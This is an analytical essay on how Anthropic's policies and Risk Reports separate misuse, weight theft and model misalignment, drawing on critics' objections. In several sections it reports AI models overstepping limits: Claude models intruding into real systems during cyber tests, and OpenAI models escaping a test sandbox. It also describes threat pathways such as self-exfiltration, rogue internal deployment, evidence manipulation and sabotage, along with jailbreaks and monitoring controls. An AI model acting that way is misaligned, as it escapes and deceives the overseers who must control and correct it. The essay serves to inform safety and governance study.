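# How Anthropic separates misalignment, misuse and the security of model weights

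## The three risks, and what Anthropic said about them in March 2023

Anthropic is the AI company that makes the Claude family of language models. Its staff have written about how such models could contribute to a catastrophe, and their recent documents treat three dangers separately. Misalignment means that a model acts on goals or dispositions its developer did not intend. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Weight theft means that someone copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, without authorisation. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. The company plans its defences along similar lines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, has separate goals for "Security", to keep intruders away from weights and training, and for "Safeguards" against misuse.

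In March 2023, before it adopted this scheme, Anthropic published a general statement of its views that divided the subject differently. The statement was mostly about misalignment, mentioned misuse once and did not mention weight theft.

### One dangerous model, three routes to harm

AI developers now plan for the possibility that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's researchers have remarked that every frontier AI lab's safety framework, including Anthropic's own, refers to biological risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities that the person could not find elsewhere. To sort out how such a model might do harm, it helps to ask who intends the harm, how they reach the model, and what would stop them.

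In the simplest case, a user who intends harm opens an account and asks for help with a weapon. The request comes through the same interface as every other customer's, so the developer can inspect it before the model answers. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs. When a biology classifier triggers on Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. A determined user will try a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) or disguise the request as ordinary research. The disguise can be convincing because makers of live vaccines do have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. For that reason, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 and only later narrowed the filter.

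Now suppose a criminal gang breaks into the company's network, or bribes an employee, and copies the weights. The gang intends the same harm as the user, but it can run the model on its own machines, where no classifier checks its requests, and retrain it until it stops refusing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in July 2026 about models whose developers publish the weights, saying that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and that nobody can withdraw the weights. Stopping the gang would take computer and personnel security. In a May 2025 report on its protections, Anthropic put these measures in a different category from its defences against jailbreaks. They include a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions, and limits on how much data can leave the network, which matter because weights are very large files. The research institute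 RAND judged in a report on securing model weights that sufficient protection might take much more investment than developers were on course to make.

In the misalignment case, a model that staff have set to work on a vaccine might begin designing a pathogen, pursuing a goal no one gave it. It doesn't need to break in, because it already runs on the company's computers with the tools and permissions staff have granted. Since there is no malicious customer to find, the developer has to rely on training the model to have better dispositions, testing it before release, and monitoring what it does. The biological example is hypothetical, but models have already done harm that no human intended. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it attributed them partly to misalignment. Its researchers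 believed that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four, but they still counted secure infrastructure as only one layer of defence and wanted the model to behave well when other layers fail.

The user and the gang have the same intentions, but they differ in whether the developer still controls the copy of the model they are using. Theft also differs from misuse and misalignment because stolen weights harm nobody until someone runs them. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) nevertheless proposed that developers report a theft of weights to the government as a critical incident in its own right. It reasoned that a model safe enough to release stops being safe once someone can steal it.

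### Two sources of risk

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. Much of it argues for expecting fast progress, and in a footnote the company put the likelihood of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic wrote that if progress is that fast, there are two common-sense reasons to worry.

One risk is the technical alignment problem. Developers may find it hard to build safe and steerable systems once those systems are about as intelligent, and as aware of their surroundings, as their designers. Anthropic compared this to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. A system much more competent than human experts could have dire consequences if its goals conflicted with human interests.

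The other reason is that rapid progress would disrupt employment, the wider economy and the balance of power within and between nations, which Anthropic thought could be catastrophic in itself. It also expected disruption and the alignment problem to make each other worse, mostly in ways that were hard to anticipate, but it did describe how disruption could make AI less safe. People in the middle of an upheaval build AI less carefully, and competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. Catastrophe might follow because those systems "strategically pursue dangerous goals", or because they make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high.

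This account doesn't obviously cover the user with the weapon project or the gang. It describes harm that nobody wanted, which can come from a misaligned system or an economic collapse. Even in the passage about races, where companies and governments behave recklessly, the harm comes from untrustworthy systems, which is a different problem from a trustworthy system being used by someone who wants to kill people.

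### Misuse in the optimistic scenario

Intentional misuse does come up later, when Anthropic lays out three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment. Anthropic named two of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of answers steer the training. In Anthropic's own Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises answers against written principles. If such methods suffice, there is very little chance of catastrophe "as a result of safety failures". The main remaining risks are extrapolations of present-day issues "such as toxicity and intentional misuse", and harms from automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In the pessimistic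 scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than humans, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn others.

These scenarios differ only in how difficult alignment is, not in how many people might want a biological weapon or how well the model weights are secured. Anthropic places misuse alongside toxicity in the scenario where it says the stakes of its own work are "(fortunately) much lower", which is odd because misuse could cause a pandemic. A defender could reply that Anthropic used "aligned" to include "harmless", so a well-aligned model would refuse to help and misuse would shrink as alignment improved. This reply has some force for a user who asks the model for help, but much less for a gang that steals the weights and can train the refusals out. The pessimistic scenario is no safer from theft, because halting development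 does little to stop someone who already has the weights.

Anthropic gave no odds for the three scenarios in the essay. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, also about how hard alignment would turn out to be, an Anthropic employee wrote that views inside the company averaged out to something close to a uniform prior, with little evidence so far to shift it. The employee called a roughly one-in-three chance of the pessimistic case "absolutely terrifying".

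### What the research was for

Anthropic sorted all its research into three kinds: capabilities (making models better at tasks in general), alignment capabilities (developing new methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and alignment science (finding out whether those methods work). It then described six current research directions, five of which mainly address the alignment problem.

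Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a neural network into algorithms that people can understand. Anthropic hoped it would expose a model that behaves well only to pass its tests. Scalable oversight uses AI to help supervise AI when humans cannot give enough feedback or can no longer tell good answers from misleading ones. Process-oriented learning rewards a model for following steps that people understand and approve, so it gets no reward for reaching a result through deception. Work on generalisation traces outputs back to training data to learn whether a model that role-plays a deceptive AI is repeating text or has learned the behaviour more deeply. To test for dangerous failure modes, researchers deliberately train traits such as deception into models too small to be dangerous, then study them.

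The remaining direction, societal impacts, comes closest to misuse. It included predicting how people might use models, and it drew on earlier papers about the problematic uses of surprising capabilities and about red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its harmful outputs. But it also covered bias, stereotyping and economic effects. Scalable oversight partly addresses misuse too, since one of its uses was to generate problematic inputs automatically and train the model to handle them, which should help against hostile users.

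Anthropic wrote less about security. The word appears twice in the body of the essay, once in a general remark that AI could be a risk to "our safety and security" and once in a list of company decisions that safety concerns shape: "corporate governance, hiring, deployment, security, and partnerships". Anthropic did not explain there what needed securing or against whom. The footnotes mostly concern forecasts of computing power and the reasons for building large models in-house. The essay does not contain the later division into misalignment, misuse and weight theft.

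### Matuschak's objection

Andy Matuschak noticed part of the gap within a month. In *Anthropic*, a page of his public working notes last updated on 7 April 2023, he complained that the two-part model of risk seemed to ignore "bad people doing bad things" completely. At the time, that category worried him much more acutely than failures of alignment. He had "zero faith" in the societal-impacts programme because he had the impression that Anthropic lacked connections to the professional circles it would need, though he acknowledged that he might not know the right people there. He also doubted that interpretability would mature in time to help much, particularly with disruption. Much of the rest of the note is about trust. Matuschak found no discussion of the incentives that would push Anthropic's founders, funders and staff to speed up.

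The objection is right about the two sources of risk. The best counterargument is that a shift in power "between nations" might cover a government turning AI on its enemies, but even that reading would not cover a lone user. The objection would be a little too strong if applied to the whole essay, given the mention of misuse in the optimistic scenario and the red-teaming work.

It is a misleading guide to what the company was doing. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on 26 July 2023, Anthropic reported spending more than 150 hours over the previous six months with biosecurity experts, testing whether its model could help with tasks such as designing and acquiring biological weapons. The project therefore probably began in late January, before the essay appeared. The experts learned to jailbreak the model and worked through a secure interface without the usual monitoring.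 They found that frontier models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, and more so as the models grew larger. Anthropic judged that the models gave bad actors little help so far, but that this help was growing fast and could become a real danger in two to three years. It placed deception by models on a longer time scale, which roughly matches Matuschak's ordering of the worries. The work also partly answers his doubt about connections, at least in biosecurity.

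A reply on LessWrong may help explain why so little of this reached the essay. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, wrote that the essay was already long and that policy material had felt "inelegant / orthogonal" beside its focus on safety. He added that when he showed Claude to members of Congress, he also broke it to illustrate the dangers, and he recalled once jailbreaking it into playing along with a question about making rabies airborne. Clark was explaining the absence of policy rather than misuse, but his anecdote suggests that misuse was a familiar topic in the company's briefings to politicians while its research essay dealt with alignment.

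The other staff replies have the same emphasis as the essay. When a reader asked whether interpretability was Anthropic's only work on inner alignment (whether a model's actual goals match the ones its training was meant to instil), the researcher Ethan Perez listed several more projects, including building small deceptive models to study. LessWrong readers worried about leaks, but mainly of ideas and capabilities that would speed up rival labs. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers asked why Anthropic was releasing Claude to the public and whether it would stop if its competitors did. Staff do not appear to have answered.

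Anthropic addressed weight theft separately in *Frontier Model Security*, published on 25 July 2023, a day before the biology results. The company acknowledged that its earlier posts had been about its approach to safety and about Claude's capabilities and applications. It called for security "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main recommendation was two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to critical systems and each must ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a reason.

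These additions built on one sentence in the March essay. Anthropic wrote that it planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond "a certain capability threshold" only if safety standards could be met, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. The plan led to the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. That kind of threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of who might use it. Once a model can help make a biological weapon, its developer has to consider customers who might misuse it and thieves who might steal its weights, as well as how the model itself behaves.

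## Misuse and stolen weights: the separate deployment and security standards

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. In the first version, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered grades of protection loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. More capable models needed higher levels, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its protections fell below the level a model needed. Anthropic also divided the risks in two ways.

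### Two divisions in the first policy

Anthropic named at least two general sources of catastrophe, misuse and "autonomy and replication". In the second, a model becomes able to spread by itself and acts against the intentions of its designers or users because methods for steering it are imperfect. Such a model could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant to misuse it.

Anthropic also distinguished deployment risks, which arise from active use of a model by customers or staff, from containment risks, which arise from "merely possessing" a powerful model. In Anthropic's examples of containment risks, a malicious actor might steal a model that could help produce weapons of mass destruction, or a model might escape on its own during internal use.

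Anthropic never crossed these two divisions. The table below does, and it is a reading of the text rather than something the company published.

| | Deployment (active use) | Containment (mere possession) |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A customer gets the model to help with a biological weapon | A thief copies the weights and uses the model to make weapons |
| **Autonomy and replication** | A model at work inside the company takes real-world actions that nobody asked for | A model escapes during internal use |

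Anthropic's planned deployment measures for ASL-3, the level above the one it assigned to its models at the time, covered unrequested actions by AI systems. They included monitoring the logs of internal use for unexpected attempts to act in the real world.

Weight theft doesn't have its own row because it is a route to harm, and either misuse or misalignment can cause that harm. Anthropic saw a significant risk of weaponised misuse if "a malicious or careless actor" stole and ran an ASL-3 model. It also saw a small risk that the model would survive and spread by itself after further advances in post-training, so a careless thief might cause a catastrophe without intending to.

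Theft and escape both leave a copy of the model running where the company can't filter its outputs or switch it off. Both can also happen before any customer has access, so Anthropic wanted containment measures in place before it trained a dangerous model, whereas deployment measures could wait until someone was going to use it. The distinction between possessing a model and using it isn't entirely clean, because a model that escapes "during internal use" is already in use. The standards divide more cleanly by the decision they govern, whether to train a model or whether to deploy it.

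The possibility of theft also affected how Anthropic measured danger. It thought that someone could almost certainly train away a model's refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost, so whether a model counted as ASL-3 depended on its underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of its willingness to refuse. An ASL-3 model had to be stored securely, but Anthropic could still release it, provided that experts first attacked it with its refusals and misuse detection in place and failed to get seriously dangerous help.

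### From containment to security

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 and replaced containment with security. An ASL now meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of model, and each had two parts. The Deployment Standard covered safe use by customers and employees, with catastrophic misuse as the main concern. The Security Standard protected models, particularly their weights, from unauthorised access, theft or compromise "by malicious actors".

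Those last words narrowed the category. A thief is a malicious actor, but the phrase doesn't clearly cover a model that copies itself out of the company, and every attacker Anthropic went on to list was a person or a human organisation. Anthropic no longer had to show that its security would stop an escaping model, though many security measures would still hinder one. A limit on outgoing data, for example, works the same whether a person or a model sends it.

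Anthropic also stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 and made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't need ASL-3 protection. It said it might refine the framework for future risks, such as AI systems that subvert their operators' goals, and it expected to require a separate argument about misaligned models once AI could automate research.

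With two standards, Anthropic could raise one without the other. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed both ASL-3 standards if it crossed the CBRN-3 capability threshold, meaning it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and the argument about misalignment, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

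### What each standard required

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". That meant mapping the ways an adversary could misuse the system, building several layers of defence and having testers attack them. It had to be highly unlikely that attackers with realistic resources could consistently get help that made them much more able to cause a catastrophe than other available tools did. The standard allowed some attacks to succeed if Anthropic found and fixed the weakness fast enough. Anthropic noted that a model might be unable to meet the standard if its developer released the weights.

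For the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It specified which attackers it meant:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist organisations | State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build novel attacks on unknown software flaws |
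| Anthropic's own employees, with exceptions | Insiders with certain kinds of access, or working for a state |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | |

Anthropic left the strongest outside attackers out of the security standard because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. So a judgement about misuse set the limits of the standard. An intelligence service might well steal the weights, but a model that mainly helps beginners would add little to its knowledge of weapons. This reasoning assumes that the service keeps its copy to itself, because beginners would have the weights too if they leaked or someone sold them on.

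The two standards also applied to different decisions. Anthropic considered meeting the ASL-3 Security Standard alone sufficient to continue training, so it could keep developing a model that it did not yet know how to release safely. If it did not meet the Security Standard, it had to pause training on any model of comparable or greater capability, even one it had no plans to release.

When a model needed protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary substitutes. It might block some answers or switch to a weaker model in the dangerous subject to limit misuse, and move the weights to an isolated network to guard against theft. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic could, as a last resort, withdraw the model to prevent misuse or delete its weights to prevent theft. It could bring a withdrawn model back once its defences improved. Withdrawal wouldn't prevent theft, because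 thieves can steal a model's weights even when no customer is using it. Anthropic expected to withdraw models or delete weights only rarely.

### Both standards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated both ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had not determined whether the model needed them but could no longer rule that out. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to CBRN weapons. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

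The deployment measures focused on universal jailbreaks, which are systematic and work reliably. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that, according to experts, making chemical or biological weapons takes a long time, often fails and would require repeated help from a model. Anthropic was therefore less worried about a model revealing a single fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Classifiers, initially trained only on biological weapons, worked in real time, and slower monitoring systems looked for anything they missed. Anthropic also paid outside testers who found universal jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks.

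Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. It had expected the security standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks, and the actual figure was 5.2%. Anthropic guarded the weights for much the same reason that it worried about universal jailbreaks. A thief would have "persistent and unfettered access" to the model and could hold the long, harmful conversations that Anthropic feared. For someone building a weapon, a stolen copy and a good universal jailbreak serve nearly the same purpose. This similarity became important in an argument over a change Anthropic had made to the security standard eight days before the launch.

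### The insiders left out in May 2025

In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covered any insider who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a "minor revision".

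Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). For CBRN-3, the danger was that large numbers of users would get access to a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and the relatively few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For AI R&D-4, the threat was generally that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

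The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He noted that Anthropic had not defined what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might exclude a large share of the technical staff. He then doubted that the company could be highly protected even against organised criminals, who commonly hack an insider and use that person's access. He also thought the exclusion made it harder for staff to hold the company to its standard, because one of the easiest ways for them to judge security is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves.

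Greenblatt had some sympathy for the CBRN argument, though he thought thieves might take an increasingly valuable model for other reasons and it could then spread widely. He was more worried about automated research, because a hostile or less careful developer could use stolen weights to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, which Anthropic had set at compressing roughly two years of AI progress into one.

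His argument about research is stronger than Anthropic's. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 might include models whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". It was describing a more capable model than one matching an entry-level researcher, but it treated theft as the main danger of automated research. Anthropic's reason in 2025 was that the threats at AI R&D-4 generally don't depend on theft. If so, it is hard to see why that threshold should require the ASL-3 Security Standard at all.

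Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic might have been out of compliance before it changed the rule, though he listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. The timing supports his suspicion but doesn't prove it. He did not consider somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 a big deal in itself, and he credited Anthropic with publishing its changes. Even with the exclusion, employees still needed a colleague's approval to reach the weights, which Anthropic expected to make a single hacked account less dangerous. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised further work against more sophisticated insiders.

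Anthropic staff defended the exclusion in a later dispute, while version 2.2 was still in force. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its security commitments, which covered attacks by corporate espionage teams. He said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft ran Claude in their own data centres, where such a team could get physical access to the machines with an executive's support. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change dealt with the concern.

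His colleague Holden Karnofsky also thought the scenario was out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited a US government definition. The policy's wording supports Habryka, because the footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights themselves, which was the kind of access he had in mind. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". Greenblatt had complained about the same phrase.

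Karnofsky's argument about the threat itself was stronger. At this level of capability, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and a cloud executive who stole Claude for commercial advantage would be unlikely to pass it to them. Habryka accepted this as a reasonable priority but thought Anthropic had communicated it badly in the policy. Karnofsky said he would push to clarify or revise the point in the next version, and he had come to doubt that such detailed commitments were a good idea.

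### One argument for use and theft

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and stopped specifying lists of controls for future models, which it had found too rigid. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. For models that help people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". This one conclusion has to cover both routes, which the 2025 policy tested separately.

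Anthropic expects the argument to require both measures that are hard to jailbreak and separate precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design novel weapons, the same kind of argument must hold against well-resourced teams. That would probably require security at about level 4 of the five in RAND's report on protecting weights.

Covering misuse and theft in a single argument fits the threat better, because a biological attack does the same harm whether the attacker jailbroke the model or stole it. It also stops a developer from treating excellent classifiers as a substitute for security, since a thief bypasses them. But a single argument leaves more to judgement. A developer could argue, as Anthropic did in May 2025, that theft by some group adds little to the overall risk, and there is no longer a fixed list of attackers to check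 that claim against. The recommendations are also for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. For the basic weapons threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects, but does not guarantee, will meet the recommendation.

At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that a developer also show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic separates this argument from the one about users and thieves because staff may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product and may be able to modify the model without permission. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

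## Misaligned models: a separate threat, and the cases that fit more than one category

Controls on users, thieves and employees are meant to restrain people, not models. In version 2 of the policy, Anthropic named models that turn against their operators only as a future risk, and covered them in neither the Deployment Standard nor the Security Standard. It first addressed them in a separate written argument, and since February 2026 they have had their own row in the policy's table of thresholds.

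### The affirmative case

Under version 2.2, Anthropic's obligations about misaligned models began at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research. At that threshold, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, presumably because a model that can automate research is more of a danger to the company using it than a help to malicious customers.

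Anthropic would have to identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had mitigated them. The evidence would cover the model's abilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic set no test for whether this argument was good enough. It had been more specific about theft, where it listed the attackers it meant to stop, and about misuse, where it described how reliably its safeguards would have to resist jailbreaks. The open-ended requirement suited a problem that nobody knew how to measure, but it left Anthropic to decide whether its own argument was sufficient.

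Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice, before the company had to produce one. They noted that the policy had so far come into force mainly to deal with human misuse. They found a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would act autonomously in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, published an independent review.

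In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out confidently and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and dropped the threshold, so it seems to have practised making the affirmative case without ever being required to make one.

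### A row for misaligned systems

Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gave the new row the heading "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". By version 3.4 in July, the heading was "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", though the description of the threat stayed the same. The policy's changelog lists "minor terminology changes" for version 3.3, effective 26 May, and nothing that fits as well for the other versions, so Anthropic probably changed the heading then.

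The row applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It must also be plausible that their sabotage could make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. For now Anthropic mainly has AI companies in mind, because a model used inside one could manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. The row might later apply to models used inside governments.

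A developer should then argue that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rest on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether a model could commit irreversible sabotage, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

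For weapons, a developer instead has to argue that the model doesn't make users or thieves significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A model crosses the weapons thresholds because of what it can help someone do. It could cross the misalignment threshold without becoming any more capable, if staff gave it more access and relied on it more. Evidence that a model is disposed not to commit sabotage is central to the argument about misalignment, but a disposition to refuse help with weapons counts for little once a thief can train it away. Anthropic mentions theft of weights in both weapons rows but not in the row on misaligned systems.

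Anthropic considers the threats together at its threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. A developer should then have arguments that address the risks from users and thieves, including those backed by leading states, from malicious insiders, and from models with dangerous goals. Anthropic adds that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the case that jailbreaks and theft are under control, as well as the case that the model itself behaves well.

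### What the Risk Reports conclude

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses, threat by threat, how much risk remains after its defences. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the danger from misaligned models "Sabotage". The second report, published on 14 August, used the policy's new name. It also covered automated research and chemical and biological weapons, both known and novel. Anthropic lists security among the mitigations, alongside deployment safeguards and alignment, rather than treating weight theft as a separate threat.

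Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a summary on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, but no higher than "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its models had saturated the company's best task-based tests.

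The weapons rating changed because of a lapse in safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without the classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Separate ratings are informative at least in this case, because the lapse was unrelated to the incidents behind the misalignment rating, and a biology classifier would not have stopped a model from breaking into somebody's website.

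The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The definition applies to a particular computation, not a whole model, and excludes honest mistakes. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

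The report distinguishes misalignment that Anthropic already has reason to believe exists, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment confined to particular contexts. For each, it breaks the risk into three factors:

Risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Anthropic argues for each part qualitatively. Some misalignment is known to occur, but the company expects little catastrophic harm from it. Severe misalignment across many situations would be much worse, but Anthropic considers it very unlikely because it thinks it would have noticed such misalignment. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, though it still rates the expected harm as low.

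Much of this depends on the claim that the models are not good at misbehaving covertly, and Anthropic concedes in the August report that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview had examined related abilities, such as opaque reasoning and keeping secrets. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice as much as it assumes, because it overlooked real intrusions during cybersecurity tests until events at OpenAI prompted a review. That is a good objection, although Anthropic was watching those tests less closely than its internal coding agents. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats.

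### The Roadmap and its shared defences

The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* organises Anthropic's plans by type of defence. Security means "preventing theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". Safeguards are meant to prevent dangerous use, whether through the company's products or inside the company, and Alignment is meant to ensure that models do not autonomously cause harm. The word "sabotage" can be confusing because the definition of Security refers to sabotage of models, while elsewhere the Roadmap, like the policy, uses the word for sabotage carried out by models.

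As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic had goals with target dates for Security and Safeguards but none for Alignment. It had retired its alignment goal, which included checking a sample of training data against the constitution, partly because that check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It acknowledged testing its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. A February passage on the same page still describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low", although the August report raised the rating.

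By January 2027, Anthropic wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI systems to search them for problems. It hopes to detect theft or sabotage of its models, departures from the constitution, and manipulation of training by insiders, attackers or AI models. These records are the clearest case of the same evidence serving more than one category. An investigator who finds an unexplained change to training data can work out afterwards whether an employee, an intruder or a model made it.

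Such records would also be relevant to the last factor in the Risk Report's formula, the share of harm left unmitigated. That share depends heavily on monitoring and restricted access, which also help against thieves and malicious staff, so part of Anthropic's argument is about security even where it rates misalignment separately.

### A model that copies its own weights out

If a model copied its own weights to a computer outside the company, the result would resemble theft, but no person would have stolen them. In the August report, Anthropic lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. Anthropic's first policy had grouped such escapes with theft, but the later Security Standard did not clearly cover them.

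Anthropic has since begun treating the problem as a security matter again. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company must contend with "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as well as the usual risk of weight theft. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. These measures can work even if nobody knows a model's goals, but they can also fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment, so a developer has good reason to care whether its models would try to escape.

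Anthropic could neglect the barriers to escape if it treated escape only as misalignment and relied on evidence that Claude is unlikely to attempt it. If it treated escape only as theft, it would prepare for people trying to get in, when the model is already running on the company's machines and doing authorised work. It would also miss a related pathway, "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running unnoticed inside the company and the weights never leave.

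Anthropic argues that it would probably mitigate an escape or a rogue deployment before either caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future escapes. He also sees no reason to assume that the consequences would be mild if Model 2, a strong model Anthropic uses only internally, escaped. His doubts are most persuasive about what happens after an escape, because Anthropic could no longer monitor the copy or shut it down.

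### A model that an insider trains to have hidden goals

Suppose an employee secretly trains a model to serve the employee's own interests. The employee is misusing privileged access and tampering with the weights. The finished model is also misaligned under Anthropic's definition, which concerns the model's computation regardless of who caused it. In the August report, the company calls such misalignment "engineered", as opposed to naturally emerging, and assesses it separately.

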